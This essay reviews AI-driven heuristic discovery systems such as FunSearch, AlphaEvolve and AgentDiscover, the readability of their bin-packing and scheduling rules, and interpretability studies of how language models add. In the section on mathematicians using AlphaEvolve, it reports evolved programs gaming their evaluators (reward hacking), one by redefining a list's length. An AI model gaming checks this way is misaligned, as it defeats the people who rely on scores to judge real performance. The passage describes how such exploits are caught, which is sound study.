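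Two systems from 2026 remove more of this fixed machinery. Their designers justify this with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop with one line of development. At each step, the model receives the results of recent attempts, including running times and error messages, and writes one new heuristic. Every few steps, it condenses this history into notes. The model chooses whether to make a small repair or try a different idea, and which lessons to carry forward. People still set the number of attempts and require the loop to keep the best heuristic found so far.

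To compare frameworks, the researchers defined a handcraftedness index, *M* + *K* + log₁₀(1 + *Q*). *M* is the number of separate components that select candidates or direct them to the model, *K* is the number of kinds of request to the model, and *Q* is the average number of model calls on a standard problem. Evolution of Heuristics has two such components, four kinds of request and 828 calls, so its index is 2 + 4 + 2.919, or 8.919.

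They then ran each framework with ten language models and measured how much the heuristics improved with better models. They defined performance as 1/*g*, where *g* is the average gap between the heuristic's solutions and good reference solutions, with a tiny constant added to *g* to avoid division by zero. They plotted performance against the models' scores on general benchmarks and fitted a straight line. A steeper slope means a framework gains more from a better model. The two problems in the table are finding a short tour of a set of cities and planning delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity. ReEvo is another framework with several human-designed stages.

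| Framework | Handcraftedness | Slope, city tours | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.00 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.92 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 8.92 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.11 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The order is the same in every column, which fits the claim that less human design lets better models do more. But the performance measure exaggerates improvements when the gap is already small. Cutting the gap from 10 to 9 per cent raises performance by about 1.1, while cutting it from 5 to 4 per cent raises it by 5. A framework that starts with a smaller gap therefore tends to get a steeper slope. The researchers also devised the index themselves, and there is no obvious reason why one component should count as much as one kind of request.

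SimpleEvol also depends on a few human choices. In a test with a weak model, Zhu and colleagues removed the requirement to keep the best heuristic so far, and the gap on small delivery problems rose from 3.08 to 11.49 per cent. Removing the notes instead raised it to 7.38 per cent.

In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let the AI tool direct the search as well as propose code. They argue that in earlier systems the model sees only the candidates that a fixed algorithm shows it. Their tool is a coding agent (a language model that can run programs and use software tools) with a database of every past idea and attempt. The agent chooses which attempts to consult, what experiments to run and when to abandon an approach. When it gets stuck, it records a lesson and ends its session, and a new agent takes over with the same database but none of the old conversation. People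 still supply the task, the evaluator and the budget, and they designed the database and the messages that keep the agent on course.

In one test, systems had to write a program that would run in as few processor cycles as possible on a simulated chip. With $25 of model use, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles. The best competing system, EvoX, reached 1,098 with $100, by which point AgentDiscover had reached 960. Having agents direct the search cannot fully explain this advantage, since CORAL also does so and reached only 1,148. The researchers attribute their advantage over CORAL to better management of the agent's memory, which people partly designed. The main results come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

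An optional second agent reads the records of earlier sessions and writes advice for later ones. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this by splitting a search into two copies at each of 15 points and giving the advice to only one copy. With the advice, the next agent beat the previous best score within two attempts in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent without it. Like Eurisko, the system produced rules about how to search for rules, but in plain language. The researchers have not analysed which strategies the agents follow, or whether those are familiar. So an engineer who can read the final program may still not know how the agent decided where to look for it.

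### Rules learned as weights

All these systems produce code, but a tool can also learn a rule as the weights of a neural network. In a paper in *Nature* in October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described a rule learned this way for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The rule updates the program as it gains experience. It takes in the program's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the program to move towards. The researchers trained the rule by having many programs use it in many environments and adjusting its weights to increase the programs' rewards. It beat hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games.

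People chose the environments, the rewards and the general form of the network, but left training to determine the update rule and what some of the learner's predictions represent. The learned rule is a network, so an engineer who dislikes part of it can't delete a line and rerun the test, as they could with the 40-point penalty in PolicySmith's cache rule.

Dwivedula and colleagues prefer code partly for this reason. They say that neural networks have outperformed fixed rules at managing caches and network traffic but are opaque, complicated to train and deploy, and slow to run. Safety concerns have also kept them out of many systems.

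### What Google says it has deployed

Machine-made heuristics are already in commercial use, according to the companies that make them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May of that year, calls the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. In addition to the rule that schedules jobs in Google's data centres, the company gives these examples:

- **Storage compaction.** Google's Spanner database periodically merges files to keep its data in order, which means writing some of the data again. Google says that AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics for these merges and reduced the amount written, relative to the amount that users asked to store, by 20 per cent.
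- **Cache replacement.** AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient rules in two days, where earlier work of this kind had taken people months. The company does not say whether the new rules are in use.
- **Compilers.** The system offered insights for new optimisation strategies, which reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 per cent.
- **Chips.** Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips.

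These are the company's claims about its own product, and the report does not give the rules or the tests behind the figures. Dean does not say what was counterintuitive about the circuit, or whether engineers later worked out why it was efficient. It may be the arithmetic circuit described in the 2025 announcement, from which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits. Google DeepMind said that this change had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly. If it is the same circuit, Google had evidence for the design that did not depend on anyone finding it intuitive.

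### The case for delegation

Dwivedula and colleagues argue that people cannot write good heuristics fast enough. The best rule for a cache depends on its size and on the requests it receives. For example, a rule that works when most requests are for new objects may fail when the same objects keep coming back. Hardware and goals change too. Experts respond by adjusting old rules or inventing new ones, but this takes so much work that complex systems such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, may run poor rules for years.

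They propose that people stop looking for rules that work everywhere. Instead, engineers would describe what they want and what a rule is allowed to do, and a tool would write a new rule whenever conditions changed. They argue that language models should be good at this because many successful human heuristics recombine earlier ones, but concede that wholly new principles may still need human insight.

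Even an engineer who enjoys designing heuristics could have too many machines and workloads to design one for each. Delegating the work would let her concentrate on choices that are hard to automate, such as how to balance speed against fairness.

PolicySmith's results support the part of the argument about specialised rules. On the recorded requests used to develop it, each of the eight rules matched or beat all 14 existing rules that the researchers tested. This test favours the new rules, because the search had selected each one for its score on those same requests. Results varied widely on other recordings from the same collections. The best of the eight beat every existing rule on 64 per cent of the recordings in its collection, and the worst did so on 14 per cent.

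The paper's title overstates its results. In both collections, the rule with the best average performance was GDSF, which a person published in 1998. The researchers calculate that if a system always used the best rule for each workload, adding the new rules to its choices would still increase its improvement over a very simple rule by 2 per cent. But the paper leaves the problem of detecting changed conditions to other systems.

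Dwivedula and colleagues also tried the method on congestion control, the rules that set how fast a computer sends data over a network. They had the model write 100 candidate rules for the Linux kernel, where a mistake can crash the machine. An existing safety checker accepted 63 at first and another 19 after the model received the error messages. In a test, the accepted rules used between 23 and 98 per cent of the available network capacity. The checker could show that a rule was safe to load into the kernel, but someone still had to decide what good performance meant and measure it.

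If a tool writes a new rule whenever the workload changes, engineers have less time to learn each rule's weaknesses, a drawback the paper leaves out. Wood and Rebera are concerned about developers replacing models before anyone has finished reviewing them, and that concern would then also apply to short pieces of code.

### The work that remains

The best evidence about what people do in practice comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to run more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems over three months. The research team mostly works at Google DeepMind and designed the interface it studied. The mathematicians could ask the developers for help and had no strict limits on computing costs, so ordinary users may find the work harder.

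Much of that work was figuring out how to state the goal. The researchers call this "intentmaking", because the mathematicians often discovered what they needed to ask for only by seeing what went wrong. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve made little progress because the score did not distinguish near misses from poor attempts. The participant suggested giving partial credit, but pointed out that slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the development team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search move through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Finding a suitable score required knowledge of both the mathematics and how the search behaves.

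Google's own experts had learned similar lessons. One of their problems was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. AlphaEvolve did better when they asked it to improve a time-limited search program and its starting arrangement than when they asked for the arrangement directly.

The tool now does part of this work too. From a short description, an AI assistant drafts the full problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. This helped mathematicians who rarely write code. One said they "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think" about what they wanted, because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess. This can be a sensible way to work if the user inspects and tests the draft, though it may sound like the intellectual laziness Wiener warned about. The interface offers a trial run that uses few resources for such tests, and participants relied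 on it heavily. The risk is greater for someone who accepts the evaluator as drafted, because the search will then optimize for a goal that nobody has thought through.

People also have to close loopholes in the evaluator. Programs often exploited these loopholes (reward hacking), and one redefined what the length of a list meant. The interface includes a second AI assistant that checks for known loopholes before an experiment begins. Bäuerle and colleagues say it caught common problems, but new ones still appeared during the searches. Participants often ran a short experiment, found how the program had exploited the evaluator, and started again with a stricter one. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, so a person has to notice the problem and decide what to change.

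The last task is to make sense of the results. An experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Participants judged them by looking at charts of the scores, pictures of the mathematical objects the programs had built, and short AI-written summaries, and seldom by reading the code. One participant could not tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some let an experiment continue after it had found a good answer, hoping for a simpler one, and some studied a promising group of programs to find an idea they could use elsewhere.

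Mathematicians can often skip reading the code because they can check the object it produces. If a program arranges spheres around a central one, a person or another program can confirm that none of them overlap. A cache rule has to keep making decisions about requests that have not arrived yet, so there is no finished object to check, and its past scores cover only the workloads that someone included in the evaluator.

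## Does readable code mean that people understand the method?

Unlike the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, an engineer who installs a scheduling rule has no finished object to check, so she has more reason to understand how the rule works. Designers of these tools often point out that she can read the rule, unlike the weights of a neural network.

### The case for code

The best-known version of this claim is in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, where Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues report that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That comparison suits their work in mathematics, where a program only a few lines long generates a set with more than 200,000 members. When they compare code with neural networks, they claim instead that a decision rule is easier to deploy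 as code, because networks typically need specialised hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against their design specifications.

In one case, reading the code taught the researchers some mathematics. They were looking for large "admissible sets", collections of strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 that are used to build larger structures. FunSearch produced a program that scored strings of 12 digits, and the researchers noticed that it treated the positions in four groups of three (one group was the first, fifth and ninth digits). They then checked the set the program built and found that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Restricting the search to sets with this symmetry let it handle much longer strings. The results raised the lower bound on how fast the larger structures can grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the biggest improvement in 20 years.

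The published programs are somewhat easier to read than the ones the search produced, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments.

### Google's scheduling rule

Google gives readability as one reason for using a rule that AlphaEvolve found. The rule helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. In May 2025 Google DeepMind said that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. These resources would otherwise be stranded. For example, a machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processor capacity is free. Assigning jobs is therefore a form of bin packing in which each bin has two capacities, memory and processor.

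Google DeepMind's technical paper on AlphaEvolve prints the function:

```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The paper shows a plot of the scores beside the function but does not explain the terms. `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and `mem_residual` is the same for memory, although "residual" suggests what is left over. If we call these shares *c* and *m*, the score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and the machine with the highest score comes first.

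The terms *c* and *m* are small when the job would take little of the machine's free CPU and memory, so they favour emptier machines. The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would take the same share of the free CPU as of the free memory. The free CPU and memory then stay in the same proportion, so the job does not bring the machine closer to running out of one while it still has plenty of the other.

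Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 8 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |

The machine with 64 GB comes last because the job would use half of its cores and hardly any of its memory. More surprisingly, the machine that the job would fill exactly comes behind two emptier ones, whereas BestFit would put it ahead of them.

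An engineer who has worked this out can predict which of two machines the function will favour. She can also see that a job that requested no memory would make it divide by zero. But she cannot learn from the code why favouring emptier machines saves resources in Google's data centres, or why the four terms should have equal weight. She also could not have calculated the 0.7 per cent saving from it. Google tested the function in a simulator, first on past workloads and then on recent ones that the search had not used, and measured the saving again after deployment.

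Google says it chose this function over a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Because the code also performed better, the choice doesn't show that Google would give up any performance for readability. Some of the other advantages don't require much understanding. For example, an engineer can edit or remove seven lines of code without knowing why they save resources. A poor score also does limited damage, because Borg uses the function only to rank machines that it has already determined can run the job.

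### c12, a rule that people could work out

FunSearch's bin-packing rules are a better test of readability, because outside experts have tried to explain them. Herrmann and Pallez began with c12, the best rule FunSearch found for bins of capacity 150 and item sizes drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 20 to 100. The code is a long list of conditions that scores each bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item.

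| Gap left in the bin | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has room for 75. BestFit would put the item there and leave a gap of 15. No item is smaller than 20, so nothing could fit in that gap. c12 gives the open bin a score of 0.97 and an empty bin, which would have 90 left, a score of 0.99, so it opens a new bin. The old bin remains available for an item of 68 to 75, which would nearly fill it, or for one of 53 or less, which would leave a useful amount of room. If another open bin could take the 60 and still have more than 21 left, c12 would use that bin before opening a new one.

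An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, since even an item of 100 leaves a gap of 50. c12 therefore never chooses a bin where the gap would be between 8 and 21. The code gives four different scores to gaps in this range, but the differences have no effect, so a reader would gain nothing by trying to work out why a gap of 12 should score higher than a gap of 9.

Herrmann and Pallez replaced the list with a simpler rule. It uses BestFit among bins that would have less than 7 units of space left after the item is placed, and otherwise FirstFit among bins that would have more than 21 left. They compared it with c12 on 1,000 random sequences of 500 items. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8 per cent of the sequences and never differed by more than one bin. On average, both used about 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit.

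Their explanation is that c12 avoids closing a bin while it still has a lot of room. This helps only if enough items arrive later to use the bins it has kept open, so c12 should do badly on short sequences. With fewer than 90 items, it is indeed worse than BestFit on average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. They measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. On the benchmark with the fewest items, BestFit used 5.81 per cent more and FunSearch's rule 5.30 per cent more. On the one with the most items, the figures were 4.94 and 2.47 per cent.

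### c14, a rule that resisted reading

FunSearch's best rule for a second problem, c14, was much harder to understand. In this problem the bins hold 100, and the item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, in this case a humped curve with few small items. c14 is far shorter than c12, with only three lines of calculation. Suppose an item has size *s*, a bin that can take it has room *r*, and the emptiest bin has room *R*. The first line gives the bin this number:

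(*r* − *R*)²/*s* + *r*²/*s*² + *r*²/*s*³

The number is almost always larger for fuller bins. The second line makes the number negative for every bin except one that the item would fill exactly. Herrmann and Pallez explain that if the rule ended there, it would put the item in a bin that the item fills exactly, or open a new bin if there were none.

The last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Two bins with the same space left can therefore get very different scores. For an item of size 50, a bin with 90 left scores about 28 if the previous bin has 60 left, and about 42 if the previous bin has 52 left. Nothing in the packing problem explains this step, because the order of the list doesn't affect how well an item fits.

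Herrmann and Pallez say that at this line they could learn no more from the code alone. They could see that a bin tends to score well if it is nearly empty or comes after a fairly full one, which made them wonder how c14 differed from WorstFit, the rule that picks the bin with the most room. They ran both rules on 50,000 items and compared the choices for each item. When both used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not. In most of those cases, WorstFit's choice would have left a gap of less than about 20.

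They concluded that c14 roughly does the following:

1. If the item fills a bin exactly, use that bin.
2. Otherwise, use the emptiest open bin, provided that more than 20 would be left in it.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

The number 20 (sometimes given as 21) doesn't appear in c14. It presumably results from the combination of the formula, the subtraction and the mix of items. c14 also departs from the description often enough to matter.

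Herrmann and Pallez say that understanding the method took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments, of which they published only the successful ones. They consider this no different from studying a black box. That is a slight overstatement, because they got the idea of comparing c14 with WorstFit from the formula. But most of their understanding came from experiments that researchers could also have run on a neural network.

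Their standard for understanding is also demanding. They quote a 2016 definition by Been Kim and colleagues, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They then ask whether someone who read the rules could have predicted that the rules would beat BestFit, and for c14 they answer no. Predicting where the next item will go is a different and usually easier task. Google's scheduling function makes its placements easy to predict, but reading it doesn't help much in predicting whether it will beat other methods. With c14, even predicting the next placement means evaluating a formula for every bin and its neighbour.

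Opaque formulas like this existed before FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez mention a rule for scheduling parallel jobs that researchers derived in 2017 with simulation and machine learning. It ranks jobs by log₁₀(*r*) × *n* + 870 × log₁₀(*s*), where *r* is the time at which the job becomes available, *n* is the number of computers it needs and *s* is its size. This formula is also readable and gives some intuition, but nobody could easily explain why 870 is the right number. Such formulas seem to be hard to explain because they are selected by their scores, whether or not a language model proposes them.

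### The two-threshold rule

Although c12 and c14 look nothing alike, Herrmann and Pallez concluded that both work for the same reason. Each fills a bin almost completely or leaves enough room for another item. They turned this into a rule with two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, put it in the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have at least *b* left, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
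3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many pairs of thresholds for each problem. The table shows how many fewer bins, on average, the best version used than its rivals.

| | Sizes 20 to 100 | Weibull sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | FirstFit, *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | WorstFit, *a* = 1, *b* = 21 |
| Compared with BestFit | 2.71% | 3.39% |
| Compared with FunSearch's rule | 0.71% (c12) | 0.12% (c14) |
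| Compared with the rule from Evolution of Heuristics | not applicable | 0.15% |

The new rule beats the machine-made rules by small margins, especially for the Weibull sizes. Choosing the best thresholds and the best of three variants for each problem gives it a slight advantage. But many other pairs of thresholds did nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. Herrmann and Pallez say that all their experiments, including the search for thresholds, take a few minutes on a laptop. FunSearch needed around a million calls to a language model.

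The simpler rule is also easier to adapt. When the mix of items changes, an engineer can choose new thresholds, whereas c12 and c14 do poorly on mixes they were not evolved for. On several other distributions, the best of the three variants, with new thresholds, beat every rule it was compared with.

Because people understand the rule, they can also work out how badly it might perform. Herrmann and Pallez calculate that it can use up to *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the fewest possible bins, where *c* is the capacity. This can happen if all the items are smaller than *b*, because the rule may then leave a gap of about *b* in every bin. For *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, that is about 19 per cent more bins than necessary. An engineer who expects short sequences or many tiny items therefore knows to use something else.

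### Whether the machine taught anyone anything

Herrmann and Pallez doubt that FunSearch contributed a scientific idea here. They found no earlier research on these two problems. Theorists had usually assumed that the packer does not know the distribution of item sizes in advance, and work on known distributions had dealt almost entirely with uniform ones that include items of nearly zero size. Herrmann and Pallez think people had probably not considered these cases important enough to study. If so, beating BestFit on them would be weak evidence that language models can solve problems that have defeated people.

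Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them to find one. A researcher who does not know whether an improvement is possible may reasonably give up after a week, whereas they had two working examples and knew how much better than BestFit these were. They describe this as an advantage for exploration rather than real insight. But even an opaque rule can be useful if people learn from it that a problem is worth their time.

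Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who designed FunSearch, had also noticed the main idea. They wrote that several of the rules use the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually choose a bin that will have more space left. They explained that this avoids small gaps that are unlikely ever to be filled. Herrmann and Pallez added the thresholds, the conditions under which the strategy works well, and a rule that others can reuse. So people understood part of the method from the start, but not enough to build on it.

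It took almost two years for anyone to finish explaining the bin-packing rules that FunSearch found. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch, and 91 of them mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the rules themselves. Several research teams had instead built better search systems and tested them on the same Weibull problem. This may be because a new system with a better score is easier to publish than an explanation of an old rule. As a result, people can leave a readable rule unexplained for years, even when anyone could study it.

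The case therefore counts against the assumption that people understand a rule because they can read it, but it does not show that machine-made rules are beyond understanding. Two experts extracted a better rule from them, and people also learned from a program's output when they found the symmetry in the admissible sets. Both discoveries happened because someone formed a hypothesis and tested it. The symmetry was easier to find because the program compared digits four places apart, which made the pattern visible in the code, while the important number in c14 was not visible in the code.

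It remains unclear how much the machine helped. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of experts the packing problem. The first group would get nothing else, the second would be told that BestFit can be beaten by 3 per cent, and the third would be told this and shown c14. If the second group did as well as the third, c14 would have helped by showing that a better score was possible, rather than through its code.

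### Making rules easier to understand

One proposal is to have the model state its idea before it writes any code. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, point out that most systems write and score a rule first and draw lessons from it afterwards. Their system instead keeps a collection of principles, changes or combines them, and writes code only to test them. For bin packing, a principle might be "leave either almost no room or plenty of room".

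They give a mathematical argument for when this should help. Let *D* be the set of *n* cases used for scoring, *K* the principle the search ends with, and *θ* the code that an ordinary search ends with. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected shortfall from the best possible performance is at most:

- principle first: *δ* + √(*I*(*K*; *D*) / 2*n*)
- code first: √(*I*(*θ*; *D*) / 2*n*)

*I* is mutual information, which here measures how closely the result reflects the particular cases in *D*. A short principle has less room than a page of code to fit their accidental features, so its *I* should be smaller. The drawback is *δ*, the most that performance can drop when a standard implementation of a principle replaces a more finely tuned one. In the packing example, the principle leaves out the values of *a* and *b*, and *δ* will be large if the standard implementation sets them badly.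 These formulas are upper limits, so the method with the lower limit won't necessarily do better.

Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for principles first made the search more efficient and the results more general, and that combining both approaches did better still. This is evidence that stated principles help the search, but weaker evidence that they help people, because the evaluator scores the code and not the explanation. A program can score well for reasons its stated principle doesn't mention, and readers will still credit the principle.

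Explanations written by language models can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The Weibull rule from Evolution of Heuristics, as Herrmann and Pallez print it, includes a line that adds 0.8 to a bin's score if the gap left would be more than three times the item's size, and 0.3 otherwise. A comment, presumably the model's own, describes this as an adjustment "to penalize large bins". But the item goes to the bin with the highest score, so the line does the opposite and favours bins with a lot of room. Checking this comment takes a minute, but checking a summary of a program with thousands of lines, such as those that AlphaEvolve's users read, could take days.

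A third approach uses experiments rather than someone's explanation of the code. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) calls for "explainable benchmarking", which measures how much each part and setting of an algorithm contributes to its performance on different kinds of problem. The tool IOHxplainer does this by running many versions of an algorithm, fitting a statistical model to the results, and analysing which choices mattered most. Herrmann and Pallez did something similar on a small scale when they varied *a* and *b* and charted the results.

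van Stein and colleagues want to link these results to descriptions of the problems. They start from the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no optimisation algorithm beats the others when no assumptions are made about the problem. An algorithm's advantage must then come from some structure in the problems it is used on, and a good explanation has to identify that structure. The explanation of c12 does so, because it refers to the lack of items smaller than 20 as well as to the rule. Their proposed loop would feed such findings back to the language model, so that later searches could use them.

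This approach could have shown that the last line of c14 matters, since deleting it changes the rule completely, but it would not have explained why subtracting a neighbour's score helps. The paper also sets out a vision rather than a finished method, and acknowledges that fully predicting how algorithms will perform on new problems is still beyond current methods and computing power.

Designers can also push the search towards simple programs. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it picks examples for the model, and AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade each program for simplicity. But length is a poor measure of how hard a rule is to understand. People could work out c12, which has more than twenty lines, but not c14, which has three. It would be better to fix a form in which every number has a meaning, such as the two-threshold rule, and let the tool choose only the numbers. This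 would not have reduced performance in the packing problems. But people identified that form only after studying rules from a less restricted search, so it may make sense to search freely first and restrict the form later.

There is little evidence on whether any of these remedies helps people understand the code. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well their searches performed, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues based their claim about interpretability on their own experience with the programs. Herrmann and Pallez likewise based their verdict that c14 is opaque on two experts' attempt to explain it. A direct test would be to have engineers predict what a rule will do, with and without a stated principle or an AI-written explanation. For example, they could predict where c12 will put an item of size 60 when the only open bin has 75 units of space left, and then whether c12 will beat BestFit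 on a sequence of 50 items. Making some of the explanations deliberately wrong would show whether the engineers had checked them against the code.

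## Can the heuristics inside a neural network be recovered?

When Herrmann and Pallez tried to explain c14, they at least had three lines of code to start from. Explaining a neural network's method starts with its weights, often billions of numbers, and no rule can be read from any single weight. But researchers can also record the numbers the network computes while it handles a case, change some of them partway through, and see how this affects the answer.

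### How training produces a method nobody wrote

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. Researchers call the numbers that the layers produce activations. The model uses the activations from the last layer to score every token that could come next. Activations vary with the text, but the weights, which determine how each layer calculates them, stay fixed after training.

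During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's scores for possible next tokens with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. If some of the text contains sums, any adjustment that raises the score of 95 after "36 + 59 =" tends to stay, whether or not it involves carrying digits. People choose the text, the measure of error and the shape of the network, but they don't choose the method the model uses to add.

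### Finding features and testing them

The search is harder because most neurons (the units that make up a layer) respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024.

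The researchers trained a replacement model to get units that are easier to name. It imitates much of the original model using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

For a single prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the diagram of these contributions an attribution graph. The researchers remove its weaker connections and group related features by hand.

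The graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. To test this, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, they gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favour Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step rather than only recalling a memorised answer, although Lindsey and colleagues say that it also used a shortcut.

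An engineer could study a bin-packing network in the same way. Suppose she finds a feature that is active whenever an item would leave a gap of less than 20. If the network starts to accept such gaps when she suppresses the feature, she has recovered part of its rule, even though nobody wrote down the number 20.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used these tools to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to totals of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a second number ending in 9 appears as ten parallel stripes.

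For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other computes its last digit.

| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the second number | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Looking up the combination | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Result | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, but they don't usually combine that fact with a rough guess at the total.

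If the paths combine in this simple way, the answer will still be right when the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would be too low, because 85 is then closer than 95, and the answer would be wrong by ten. A child who forgets to carry also gets 85, so an engineer couldn't tell from this mistake alone which method produced it. But 31 + 44 requires no carrying, so the child wouldn't make that mistake there, while a bad estimate could still put the model's answer off by ten. An engineer who knew the model's method would therefore know to test easy sums that need no carrying.

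The researchers also found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in many texts that contain no written sum, which they could not have discovered by testing sums alone. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. A fault in this part of the network could therefore produce wrong dates as well as wrong sums.

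### Two descriptions of the same network

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), gives a less tidy account of how models do arithmetic. It examines whether four models that are now old (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) had learned a general procedure or memorised the answers.

They first located the parts that mattered. The model would process "226 − 68 =", but with the activations of one component replaced by those from another sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 much less likely or 38 much more likely, the component was important. The researchers call the important components a circuit, and they measured how much of the model's performance the circuit accounts for with the formula

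*F* = (*C* − *N*) / (*M* − *N*)

*M* is the intact model's score for the correct answer, relative to the highest-scoring token. *C* is the same score when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activity, and *N* is the score when every component is set to its average. In the smaller Llama model, *F* averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the answers right. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule picks out 158, but many of them slightly raise its score. A program that compared the neurons with types of rule the researchers had defined classified 91 per cent of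 the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on sums to which that type of rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. Accuracy did not collapse because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a particular sum did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

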